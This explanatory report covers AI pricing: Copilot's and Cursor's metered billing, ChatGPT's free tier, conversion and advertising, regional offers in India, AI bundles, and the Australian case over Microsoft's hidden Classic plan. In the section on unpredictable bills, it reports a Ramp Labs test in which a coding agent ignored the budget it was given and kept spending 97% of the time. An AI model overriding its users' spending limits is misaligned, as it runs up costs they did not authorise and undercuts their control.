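The new plans cost $8 to $200 a month and include a weekly allowance that covers only Cursor's own models, according to the company's *Models & Pricing*. Subscribers to the $30 plan and above can also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but they pay the full API list price for every request, out of prepaid credit. In less than 18 months, a new customer's included use of these outside models went from 500 requests to $20 worth and then to nothing. Existing customers could keep their old plans.

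Cursor's sales kept growing after the 2025 change. They roughly doubled to about $4 billion between February and June 2026, according to Forbes figures cited by Amplifying, which tracks AI coding tools. That growth came many months after the change and may have had other causes, such as new products. Sales figures also don't show Cursor's margin, which depends on what it pays the model firms. Amplifying describes Cursor's investment in its own models as partly an attempt to gain control over its pricing.

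### GitHub Copilot's move to credits

GitHub, a Microsoft company where programmers store and share code, made a similar change to its Copilot assistant on 1 June 2026. Subscribers previously had a limited number of "premium requests" and could continue with a cheaper model after using them up. GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and several hours of agent work could cost a customer the same, and that it had absorbed much of the rising cost.

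The monthly fees stayed at $10 for Copilot Pro, $39 for Pro+, $19 per person for Business and $39 per person for Enterprise. Each plan now includes credits worth as much as its fee. Agents and chat use credits at the models' API list prices, while simple code suggestions remain free. Copilot no longer falls back to a cheaper model. According to *GitHub Copilot Is Switching to Usage-Based Billing on June 1* (VibecodedThis, 2026), a credit is worth one cent, so the price of an action is much easier to work out than with video credits.

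At Sol's list prices, Copilot Pro's $10 allowance buys about 1,100 short chat replies or five hours of agent work. If GitHub pays no more than list price for the models, the earlier formula gives a break-even utilisation of 100% or higher for any plan whose allowance is worth no more than its fee. The free code suggestions add some cost. By contrast, full use of a $200 ChatGPT plan was worth 70 times its fee in June.

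For the first three months, GitHub gave Business customers $30 in credits instead of $19, and Enterprise customers $70 instead of $39. If GitHub paid full list price for the models, it would have lost money on Business customers who used more than 63% of their credits and on Enterprise customers who used more than 56%.

People who had paid for a year of Pro or Pro+ kept the old request system, with the same fee and number of requests, until their plan expired. But GitHub raised the number of requests that models used up per prompt, so the same fee covered fewer prompts to those models.

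Some customers faced very large increases. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* collects complaints from forums and social media. A hundredfold increase on the $10 plan means about $1,000 of use a month at list prices, so the worst complaints came from people who had been getting far more use than they paid for. In *GitHub Copilot's metered billing*, the developer Struyf expected to pay about €600 more a month, based on a period that included a holiday. Struyf still thought the change was good because the old price had been subsidized.

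GitHub had tried to avoid Cursor's mistake by announcing the change more than a month ahead and letting customers preview their new costs. Individual subscribers also pay for extra use only if they set a budget for it, according to an update that GitHub (2026) published on the day the change took effect. Individual sign-ups, which GitHub had paused in April, were still closed that day.

The financial effect is hard to judge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October that credit use by GitHub's agent features had more than doubled, as Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. If he was comparing the quarter ending in September with the one before, the increase may not mean much, because Copilot had charged in credits for only one month of the earlier quarter and steady use would have tripled the total. Many of the credits customers use are also included in their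 subscriptions, so credit use can grow much faster than revenue.

### Efficient use and unpredictable bills

Metering gives customers a reason to avoid waste. TechSpot reports that many developers reconsidered their long chats and choice of model once Copilot charged for tokens. The provider has less need for usage limits because heavy users pay for what they use. GitHub promised to loosen its limits after the change.

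Customers can only economise if they know what a task will cost and what it is worth. Uber overspent an AI budget set in 2025, mostly because of Claude Code. Willison isn't surprised that Uber failed to predict demand for a tool that improved so much after the budget was set. Uber's chief operating officer said the company couldn't yet link its use of Claude Code to the projects it completed. An individual paying by the token has the same problem on a smaller scale, and many people prefer a flat fee even when it costs them more.

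Agents make costs harder to control because they decide how many steps to take. Ramp Labs, part of the business spending company Ramp, gave a coding agent information about its budget, and the agent consistently ignored it. The researchers then made the agent choose at each limit whether to stop or spend more, and it continued 97% of the time when more spending was the default. An instruction to save money is therefore a weak safeguard, and customers need a cap that the software enforces.

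A spending cap limits the bill, but work may stop before it is finished. Companies can reduce this problem by pooling employees' credits, which individual subscribers cannot do. Suppose ten employees have Copilot Business, with $19 of credits each. Nine use $10 worth and one uses $100 worth, which together equals the $190 they have. With separate allowances, the company would pay $81 extra for the heavy user while $81 of the others' credits went unused. GitHub lets businesses pool credits, so this company would pay nothing extra.

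## Free users, cheap plans and advertising

In early December 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, and roughly eleven in twelve paid nothing, according to figures in Faisal (2026), *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Every question free users ask uses computing time that OpenAI pays for.

OpenAI accepts this cost partly because some free users subscribe later, once they rely on the service and run into its limits. People who regularly use ChatGPT at home may also want it at work, where their employer pays. OpenAI can also train its models on free users' chats unless they opt out, and advertisers will pay to reach a large audience. 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, named trust and ways of making money as investors' two main concerns, and was optimistic about making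 money from the company's many free users.

### How much subscribers can cover

However a company books the cost of free users in its accounts, the money has to come from subscribers, advertisers or investors. The free tier pays for itself without investors' money if:

*c* × *m* + *a* ≥ (1 − *c*) × *k*

Here *c* is the conversion rate, the share of users who pay for a subscription, and *m* is the monthly margin on each subscriber, in dollars. Advertising brings in an average of *a* per user per month across all users, and each free user costs *k* per month to serve.

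In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, according to Search Engine Land. If OpenAI kept a hypothetical $10 a month from each consumer subscriber after paying to serve them, it would have $500 million a month, or about 59 cents for each of the other 850 million users. At $5 per subscriber, it would have about 29 cents for each.

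By December OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal points out that this total includes business plans, unlike February's 50 million, so the table also shows a February figure with business users added.

| Date and plans counted | Paying | Weekly users | Conversion rate | Covered per free user, at a $10 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, consumer plans | 50 million | 900 million | 5.6% | $0.59 |
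| February, consumer and business plans | 59 million | 900 million | 6.6% | $0.70 |
| December, consumer and business plans | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 8.3% | $0.91 |

In October 2024, when ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users, Friar said that 5% to 6% of free users signed up for the paid product, according to PYMNTS (2024). Her figure may not measure quite the same thing as the share of users who pay at a given moment. But it suggests that the proportion who paid changed little as ChatGPT's audience more than tripled over the next 16 months, and that growth alone did little to improve the balance.

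The rise during 2026 followed the worldwide launch of ChatGPT Go, the $8 plan, in January. If Go accounts for most of the rise, the extra subscribers may have added less money than their number suggests. For example, if the first 59 million subscribers still earned OpenAI $10 each and the 41 million new ones earned it $4 each, their combined revenue would cover about 69 cents per free user, almost exactly what the smaller number of subscribers covered in February.

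### Making free answers cheap

Whether 69 or 91 cents is enough depends on which model is used. PYMNTS reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users sent 1 billion messages a day, which works out to about 100 a month each. The table shows the cost of 100 requests at OpenAI's October 2026 list prices, for the earlier examples of short replies and long reasoning answers. Luna is the small model that serves ChatGPT's free users, and Sol is the main model on the $20 Plus plan.

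| 100 requests a month | On Luna | On Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All short replies | 4.5 cents | 90 cents |
| 93 short replies and 7 long reasoning answers | 11 cents | $2.27 |

OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than these prices, and people may send more messages now than they did in 2024. Still, the gap between the two models is wide enough to determine whether OpenAI can afford a free tier. Subscribers earning OpenAI $10 each could easily cover a typical free user's text chats on Luna, but would barely cover the short replies on Sol.

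If seven in every hundred answers are long, the bill more than doubles on either model, which explains why OpenAI stopped switching free users to reasoning automatically in December 2025. Images are also expensive. One that takes a single chip ten seconds to generate costs about 0.8 cents in the earlier example, as much as 18 short Luna chats at list price. ChatGPT's free tier therefore has unlimited text but limits images and file uploads.

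A provider can also leave its most demanding features out of the free tier. In December OpenAI extended "dots" to Plus subscribers worldwide. These assistants keep working on a person's behalf without waiting for a request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists Plus, Pro and the business plans, but not Free or Go. An assistant that looks for cheaper internet deals all month could use far more tokens than its user would ever type.

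These savings are limited because free users judge the paid product partly by the free one. Someone who gets poor answers from a small model may switch to a competitor before considering a subscription.

### ChatGPT's advertisements

OpenAI began showing ads to some American users on the Free and Go plans in February 2026. The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers, according to The Keyword's *ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly active users*. OpenAI chooses ads to suit the current conversation. It may also use the user's other ChatGPT activity, depending on the country and the user's settings. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that ads don't influence the answers and that advertisers can't see private conversations.

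Babu (2026) reported in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* that by late March OpenAI's advertising business had more than 600 advertisers and over $100 million in annualised revenue, and that the company was preparing to expand it to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. At the end of August, OpenAI announced annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion, tens of thousands of advertisers and availability in more than 40 countries. It was also about to let advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa buy ads directly through its website.

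*Annualised* revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads. The measure can mislead when sales are seasonal. In early December, after the Cyber Monday shopping day on 30 November, Friar put annualised ad revenue at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

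| Date in 2026 | Annualised ad revenue | Approximate weekly users | Ad revenue per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | 900 million | 0.9 cents |
| End of August | $1 billion | 1 billion | 8 cents |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | 1.2 billion | 14 cents |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | 1.2 billion | 21 cents |

These averages include people who see no ads, so users in countries with ads bring in more than average. The March figure came entirely from the United States. Even 14 cents a month would cover a typical user's text chats on Luna about three times over at list prices, but less than a sixth of the same chats on Sol. OpenAI also has to pay for images, uploads and its advertising staff.

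Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, which reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). At August's rate, ads would have supplied $250 million of that, or 2.5%. In the balance condition, a $10 margin per subscriber brings in 83 cents per user in December, six times as much as ads did before the holidays.

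The advertising revenue from a question depends on its subject. In most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or bid for results such as purchases. A student's question about a poem can cost as much to answer as a manager's question about accounting software, but few companies will pay to advertise beneath the student's question. Advertising may therefore never cover the cost of serving free users who mostly want help with homework, however many questions they ask.

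Ad revenue could also fall if advertisers are disappointed. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI's announcement cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. If that means $3 of sales per dollar of advertising, and the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for its goods, it got back 90 cents for every dollar it spent on ads, a loss of 10 cents. A shop with higher margins would have profited, but OpenAI presumably picked one of its better results.

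### An ad now or a subscriber later

An ad brings in money immediately but may annoy a person who would otherwise have subscribed. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* models a provider that weighs this trade-off and chooses whether to include an ad each time it answers a non-subscriber's question. Both kinds of answer are free to the user and cost the provider the same to produce, so the ad-free answer is better only because it has no ad.

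If the person reads an answer with an ad, the provider earns advertising income. If they read one without an ad, the provider earns nothing now, but the person's good experience with the service accumulates. This makes them more likely to keep using it, and they subscribe once their experience passes a threshold. Accumulated ads make them more likely to leave for good. The provider should show an ad if:

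expected ad income now + future value of the user after an ad ≥ future value of the user after an ad-free answer

Future value means expected later earnings from that person, with earnings counting for less the later they come. The formula leaves out the cost of answering the current question because the provider pays it either way. Inference costs affect the decision through future value, and for people close to subscribing, the costs of the free and paid tiers have opposite effects.

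Suppose someone will subscribe next month for $20 if they see no ads this month, and will otherwise stay on the free tier. Ads bring in 50 cents a month. The table shows this month's ad income plus next month's earnings after serving costs. It leaves out later months and this month's serving cost, which is the same in both cases.

| Monthly cost of a free user | Monthly cost of a subscriber | Earnings with ads | Earnings without ads | More profitable choice |
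|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $8.00 | $0.80 | $12.00 | No ads |
| $0.20 | $19.50 | $0.80 | $0.50 | Ads |
| $0.60 | $19.50 | $0.40 | $0.50 | No ads |

When a subscriber costs $19.50 to serve, a new subscription adds so little profit that the provider does better by showing ads. If free users become more expensive to serve, the provider has more reason to move them to a paid plan, and an ad-free answer is again more profitable. The effects are less clear for users who aren't close to subscribing.

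In the model, all subscribers have the same inference cost. Under a flat fee, however, the people most eager to subscribe may be the most expensive to serve. A provider that could identify these heaviest users might prefer to keep them on a free plan with ads and strict limits.

In the model, ad-free answers are also the better choice when users strongly dislike ads or when competitors improve. If users can easily switch, fewer of them read the answers with ads, so the ads earn less. The rest of the argument about competition is an assumption that good experiences become relatively more valuable when users are harder to keep.

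The researchers simulated 500 users over 20 periods under four policies. Showing ads every time brought in more money early on but left fewer active users and subscribers. Never showing ads produced the most subscribers but had the highest initial cost. The most profitable policy was to decide whether to show an ad based on the user and the question. These results illustrate the model's assumptions but can't confirm them, because they contain no data on how people react to ads in ChatGPT.

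The main model's assumption that seeing more ads makes people more likely to subscribe, perhaps to get rid of them, is especially open to doubt. An extension in the appendix assumes the opposite. Real users could react either way, and the difference matters a great deal to a company deciding how many ads to show. ChatGPT Go complicates the choice further. Every subscriber in the model is ad-free, but Go subscribers may see ads, so OpenAI can collect both a fee and advertising income from the same person.

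A provider that gives more weight to later earnings should show fewer ads. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main goal in a memo in early December 2026, ahead of a planned share sale in 2027. The provider in the model maximises nearly the same thing, but with costs subtracted. This goal doesn't require more ads, since a patient company could pursue it by winning subscribers. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of expanding the user base, which suggests that the company now gives less weight to later years.

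### Trust, and Anthropic's decision to stay ad-free

In March, OpenAI told Babu that it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from ads and that users rarely dismissed them. In August, it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong. These claims are weak evidence without the underlying figures, because OpenAI is reporting its own measures and has an interest in reassuring users and investors.

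According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 900 million in late February 2026, or a little over 20 million a month. From then until early December, while ads spread to dozens of countries, it gained more than 30 million a month. Ads evidently didn't stop the growth, although it might have been faster without them. User growth doesn't show whether people trust the answers as much as before, or whether they now avoid certain subjects.

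On 4 February 2026, just as OpenAI was preparing to launch its ads, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promised to keep conversations with Claude free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placements. The company argued that people tell an AI assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and that an appreciable share of Claude conversations involve sensitive or deeply personal subjects.

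Anthropic's main argument is that advertising would change an assistant's incentives. In its example, a user mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one supported by ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. If advertising could influence the answer, the user might be unable to tell whether a recommendation had a commercial motive.

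OpenAI partly addresses this objection by labelling ads and keeping them separate from the answers. Anthropic objects to this format too, because separate ads still reward a company for keeping people in the app longer and bringing them back more often, even though the most helpful conversation may be short. Anthropic also argues that ads tend to spread once a company has built them into its revenue targets. OpenAI's change of priorities gives this argument some support. At the end of August OpenAI called protecting users' trust its "North Star", and about three months later Brockman's memo gave that place to revenue. Neither statement shows that advertisers have influenced any answers.

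A flat subscription fee gives providers an incentive to keep answers short and use cheaper models. Advertising creates the opposite incentive, but neither always serves the user's interest. Dissatisfied subscribers can at least stop paying, whereas free users can only stop using the service.

Anthropic can also afford its position more easily because most of its revenue comes from metered use, largely by businesses, and it doesn't have to support a free audience on the scale of ChatGPT's. It acknowledges that its choice has trade-offs and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It promises to explain its reasons if it changes course. For people who can't afford its current plans, it plans to keep improving the smaller models behind its free tier, and it may consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices.

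### Low prices and free years in India

OpenAI had already tried regional pricing. It launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, about $4.60, when Plus cost ₹1,999. The plan reached Indonesia the following month and the rest of the world in January 2026. A low price makes sense in a country where few people can afford $20, if the plan uses a model that is cheap to run. At Luna's list prices, $4.60 a month pays for about 340 short chats a day.

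According to OpenAI, the number of paying subscribers in India roughly doubled within about a month of Go's launch, but revenue may not have. If all the earlier subscribers had Plus and all the new ones chose Go, revenue would have risen by only 20%. If more than a quarter of the Plus subscribers had also switched to Go, revenue would have fallen. Go is most profitable when it attracts people who would never have paid for Plus.

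In November 2025, OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go to users in India who signed up during a promotional period or already subscribed. A temporary offer like this gets people used to the service, and whether it recovers its cost depends on how many keep subscribing once they have to pay.

Suppose a free year of Go costs OpenAI 30 cents a month more per person than ordinary free use, or $3.60 for the year. If each person who then subscribes stays for a year and brings in $3 a month after tax and serving costs, OpenAI earns $36 from each subscriber. Ten percent of the people who took the offer would have to subscribe for OpenAI to recover the cost, compared with the 8.3% of ChatGPT users who pay worldwide. OpenAI also loses fees from people who would have paid without the offer. If 5% would have subscribed for both years, more than 20% have to pay in the second year for the offer to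 leave OpenAI better off. These amounts are illustrative, but they show why a large number of sign-ups doesn't make a free year a success. Advertising to the people who return to the free tier could lower the required share.

Mobile operators have made similar offers in India. In July 2025, Airtel began giving its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, a subscription to an AI search service. That October, its competitor Jio started offering 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan to customers with unlimited 5G, beginning with people aged 18 to 25. These offers give customers a reason to stay with the operator or choose a more expensive phone plan, and the AI company reaches millions of people whose phone numbers and payment details the operator already has.

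Who bears the inference cost depends on the contract. If the operator pays a fee for every customer who activates the offer, the AI company can cover its costs even if nobody subscribes afterward. When the operator pays nothing, the AI company bears the cost itself, as OpenAI does with its free year of Go. In either case, the cost depends on how many people activate the plan and how much they use it, so the number of eligible customers, 360 million for Perplexity Pro, is a poor guide to the total.

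The first free years of Go ended in November 2026, and Jio's first 18-month offers last until about April 2027. If OpenAI's count of 100 million paying subscribers includes people still in a free year, ChatGPT's true conversion rate is below 8.3%, and the count could fall as more of those years end.

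## AI features included in other subscriptions and devices

Jio's customers in India got Google's AI plan with a phone service they were buying anyway. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and Samsung also bundle AI with office software, cloud storage, a delivery membership or a phone. People who buy a standalone AI plan usually intend to use it, but many who buy a bundle rarely use the AI feature, and their payments help cover the cost of serving those who do.

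### Three dollars from everyone

Suppose an office software subscription costs $10 a month and leaves the provider $7 after costs. The provider adds an AI assistant and raises the fee to $13. If 20% of subscribers use the assistant and each of them costs $8 a month to serve, the average cost is $1.60 and the provider keeps $1.40 of the extra $3:

gain per subscriber = price increase − share who use the feature × monthly cost per user

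The table shows the gain for other levels of use, before any cancellations.

| Share of subscribers who use the feature | $4 per user | $8 per user | $15 per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.60 | $2.20 | $1.50 |
| 20% | $2.20 | $1.40 | $0 |
| 40% | $1.40 | −$0.20 | −$3.00 |
| 60% | $0.60 | −$1.80 | −$6.00 |

At a cost of $8 per user, the gain disappears once 37.5% of subscribers use the feature. Smaller increases in both usage and cost per user have the same effect, since 30% of subscribers at $10 each also works out to an average of $3 per subscriber. A provider that sets the price in the first year, when few people have tried the assistant, could easily lose the gain later if usage or costs rise.

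Each cancellation loses the original $7 as well as the new $3. If only people who don't use the assistant cancel, the $1.40 is gone once 14% of subscribers have left. If users and non-users cancel at the same rate, it is gone at about 17%. The actual threshold is probably closer to 14%, since people who never use the assistant have the most reason to resent paying for it.

The alternative is to sell AI as an optional extra, which mostly attracts people who will use it heavily. Until January 2025, companies on the Business Standard plan for Google's business software paid $12 per employee per month and could add Gemini, Google's AI assistant, for another $20 per employee. Google then included Gemini in the plan and raised the price to $14. An extra $2 from every employee brings in as much as $20 from one in ten, so the change raised revenue if companies had been buying Gemini for fewer than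 10% of employees. It probably also raised inference costs, because many more people could use Gemini.

A bundle can earn more than separate sales even when every buyer values both parts. Suppose one customer would pay $11 for office software and $3 for AI, and another would pay $5 and $9. Sold separately at the best prices, $11 and $9, the products bring in $20. A bundle at $14 brings in $28, because each customer values the pair at $14. If AI costs the provider $4 for each customer who has it, the bundle still earns more, $20 against $16. At a cost of $8, both approaches earn $12, and at higher costs selling separately earns more. Ordinary software never reaches that point because an extra user costs almost nothing.

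### Copilot in Microsoft 365

In January 2025, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. US prices rose by $3 a month, to $9.99 for Personal and $12.99 for Family. Both plans included 60 AI credits a month for using Copilot in the Office apps, but on the Family plan only the account owner got them.

With that limit, the increase could have covered Microsoft's costs even if every subscriber had used all their credits. If a credit pays for one short reply of the kind priced earlier, using all 60 would cost 54 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices. If every request also included a 20,000-token document, the total would be about $2.90, still less than the $3 increase. Microsoft's own costs may be quite different from these list prices.

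Few subscribers seem to have left. In the quarter ending in June 2025, Microsoft reported 89 million consumer subscribers, 8% more than a year earlier, while revenue from their subscriptions rose about 20%. Revenue per subscriber therefore rose about 11%, although many people with annual plans had not yet renewed at the new price. Subscriber numbers don't measure how many people wanted Copilot or knew they could avoid paying for it.

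Microsoft introduced a Premium plan at $19.99 a month in October 2025 for people who want more AI. A year later it emailed consumer subscribers about a broader change. *Microsoft 365 Family Copilot Sharing* (Office Watch, 2026) reports that up to six people on a Family or Premium plan will be able to share one Copilot allowance. *Microsoft 365 Consumer Subscriptions Are Transitioning to Shared AI Benefits* (Giret, 2026) adds that storage will also become a shared pool.

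Microsoft had not announced the size of the AI allowance or a starting date. If the allowance stayed near 60 credits, six people sharing it would have about ten requests each, as Office Watch points out. If Microsoft instead gave each person 60 credits, and all six used them on long documents, the monthly cost in the example above would be about $17, nearly six times the 2025 price increase. A shared allowance lets Microsoft advertise AI for the whole family without risking that cost.

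Storage on the Family and Premium plans drops from 6 terabytes to 2, immediately for new customers and at the first renewal on or after 2 May 2027 for existing ones. Most families will notice only if they store a lot of video. But because the plans now include more AI and less storage, comparing the fee before and after understates what some subscribers give up for Copilot.

Microsoft limits its exposure differently with small businesses. *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) reports that the fee per employee covers "everyday" AI work, while longer work by agents can use credits that Microsoft bills separately. Microsoft delayed this separate billing for new customers to 1 December and set a default cap of 4,000 credits per user per month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*). At Microsoft's 2025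 price of one cent per credit, the cap would allow $40 of extra spending per employee a month. A small business that wants a predictable bill has to lower the cap itself.

### The cheaper plan Microsoft didn't mention

Subscribers who didn't want Copilot could keep their old features at the old price by switching to a "Classic" plan. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had hidden this option. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, about 2.7 million customers with automatic renewal received two emails about the new price. Neither the emails nor a blog post about the change mentioned the Classic plan. To find it, subscribers had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

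The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. The regulator alleges that Microsoft deliberately left Classic out to keep more people on the expensive plans. In court papers quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, the regulator argued that the omission "minimised the number of consumers opting out".

The bundling formula shows what Microsoft stood to gain. In the example with a $3 increase, if nobody cancels but some people who don't use the assistant switch to a plan without it at the old price, the provider loses $3 for each of them and saves nothing, since they weren't using it. Once 47% of all subscribers have switched, the remaining fees no longer cover the cost of serving the people who use the assistant. An easy opt-out therefore makes the assistant an optional extra again, paid for mainly by its users.

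Ten days after the case began, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft apologises for AI confusion, offers refunds* reports that the company admitted its communication about the plans had been unclear and had fallen short of its standards. Microsoft told Family subscribers by email that if they switched to Classic, at A$14 a month, by 31 December 2025, it would refund the difference in price since their first renewal after 30 November 2024. It also warned that Classic might not receive new features. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users for hiding subscription options* reports that the refund links in the apology didn't work.

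People had to act to get the refund, and those who had never noticed the increase were also likely to miss the email. If all 2.7 million customers paid the higher price for a year, Microsoft collected between A$108 million and A$135 million extra. Its benefit must be lower, because some people would have chosen Copilot anyway. The maximum penalty for each breach is the largest of A$50 million, three times the benefit from the breach or, if the court can't determine the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

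The Federal Court does not appear to have ruled on the Australian case by early December 2026. *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, still listed the case as open in August. The refund offer is therefore the only known result, and Microsoft made it without a finding that it had broken the law.

Regulators elsewhere have taken different views of much the same conduct:

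- New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to investigate, according to Gelling (2025), in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*.
- The Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation in June 2026. It was concerned that Microsoft had given the information in fragments and moved people to the more expensive plan by default. Microsoft promised to cooperate, as reported by Calatayud, in *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*.
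- Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own in July 2026. An annual Personal plan cost £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*. The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), its page on the case, schedules evidence gathering until December and states that it has made no finding.

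The British authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, so the risk is large compared with £25 a year per customer. None of these cases challenges bundling itself. A company could avoid the problem by listing the cheaper plan in the renewal email, and it would then learn how many subscribers were willing to pay for AI.

### Storage, deliveries and phones

Google bundles AI with cloud storage. When it launched its first combined plan in February 2024, 2 terabytes cost $9.99 a month without AI and $19.99 with it, so the AI effectively cost $10. By May 2025, about 150 million people subscribed to Google One, its storage service, but Google said only that "millions" had the AI plan. Most customers had therefore chosen not to pay for AI when they could buy storage alone. Storage suits a bundle because people who have filled it with photos find it hard to leave, and the space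 they don't fill costs Google little. By late November 2026, Google had increased the storage in the $19.99 plan to 5 terabytes to make AI more attractive. Microsoft, by contrast, has been cutting storage as it extends AI to more people.

Amazon included Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant built on large AI models, in its Prime membership. When it announced the service in February 2025, Alexa+ alone was priced at $19.99 a month, while Prime, which also included free deliveries and video, cost $14.99. People had little reason to buy Alexa+ alone, so the $19.99 price is a poor measure of what the assistant costs Amazon or what people would pay for it. In February 2026, Amazon opened the service to everyone in the United States and added free chat on the web and in its app for people without Prime.

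Amazon didn't raise the Prime fee when it announced Alexa+, so it has to recover the assistant's cost from members who stay longer or buy more. Suppose the assistant costs an average of 50 cents a month per member and Prime otherwise earns $5 a month per member. Amazon then needs 11% more members, or 50 cents more monthly profit from each one's shopping, to be as well off as before. Amazon said early users talked to Alexa+ two to three times as often as to the old Alexa. More conversation helps Amazon if it leads to purchases, but it also raises the cost of running the assistant.

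Apple and Samsung charge nothing extra for AI on their recent phones. Apple Intelligence launched in October 2024 with tools for writing, summaries and pictures. Samsung launched Galaxy AI in January 2024 with features such as live translation of phone calls, and promised to keep them free until the end of 2025. After that, Samsung kept the basic features free but reserved the right to charge for enhanced ones. It had expected Galaxy AI to be on 400 million devices by the end of 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. Because Apple offered similar tools at no charge, Samsung could have lost more in phone sales than it earned by charging for the basic features.

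| Bundle | What customers pay | AI included | Known reach | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Personal and Family | $3 a month more, from January 2025 | Copilot with 60 credits a month | 89 million subscribers, June 2025 | Shared family allowance announced October 2026 |
| Google AI plans | $4.99 to $199.99 a month, November 2026 | Gemini with 400 GB of storage or more | "Millions" on the first AI plan, May 2025 | Storage on the $19.99 plan up from 2 TB to 5 TB |
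| Alexa+ | Nothing beyond Prime | Voice assistant and chat | Open to everyone in the US since February 2026 | Free chat for people without Prime |
| Apple Intelligence | The price of a recent device | Writing, summary and image tools | No count of users | Deal for Google's models, January 2026 |
| Galaxy AI | The price of a recent device | Translation, writing and photo tools | Target of 800 million devices in 2026 | Basic features stayed free after 2025 |

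Whether a bundle covers its AI costs depends on how many customers use the AI, but most figures for reach count everyone who could use it. The closest figure for actual use came from Samsung, which said in 2025 that more than 70% of Galaxy S25 owners used Galaxy AI. At that level, a $3 monthly increase paid by every customer would cover only about $4.30 of monthly cost per active user. High usage is easier for Samsung to cover because many of its features are cheap to run.

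Some of these arrangements involve payments between companies. Testimony in an American antitrust case in April 2025 showed that Google was paying Samsung every month to preinstall Gemini on its phones. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base its next models on Google's, at a price that Bloomberg had earlier reported was expected to be about $1 billion a year. At that price, the licence would add about $4 to the cost of each of the roughly 240 million iPhones Apple sells a year. A phone maker may therefore pay Google or be paid by it, depending on whether its need for Google's model is greater than Google's need for its users.

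### One sale, then years of cloud costs

Subscribers keep paying for as long as they use a service, but the buyer of a device may pay once and send requests to the maker's servers for years. If the maker sets aside *H* dollars from each sale and the average device costs *k* dollars a month to serve, the money lasts *H* / *k* months. With $60 set aside and a monthly cost of $1.50, it lasts 40 months. Serving a device for five years costs $90, which leaves the maker $30 short.

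Growing sales can hide the shortfall for a while. Suppose a company sells a million of these devices a year and each lasts five years. It eventually serves 5 million devices at a cost of $90 million a year, which it can cover with $90 from each new sale. If sales then fall by half, the money from new sales also halves, but the number of devices in use takes five years to halve. The company has to cover the difference itself, start charging people who already own the device, or switch off the service.

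Amazon had this difficulty before it had large AI models to pay for. It sold Echo speakers cheaply and offered Alexa for free, hoping that people would shop by voice. Its devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. That total includes hardware and development, not just the cost of answering questions, but the speakers clearly didn't bring in enough to cover the spending around them. Including Alexa+ in Prime ties its running costs to a fee that members pay every month.

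The next table compares four ways of funding the same hypothetical device over five years. Processing on the device adds $25 for memory and a better chip. The subscription costs $5 a month. In the last row, cloud features are free for two years, after which 20% of owners subscribe for the remaining three and the rest lose the features.

| Structure | Result per device at $1.50 a month | Result if cloud use doubles |
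|---|---|---|
| Cloud features free for the life of the device | −$90 | −$180 |
| Processing on the device | −$25 | −$25 |
| Required subscription, kept for five years | $210 | $120 |
| Two free years, then an optional subscription | −$10.80 | −$57.60 |

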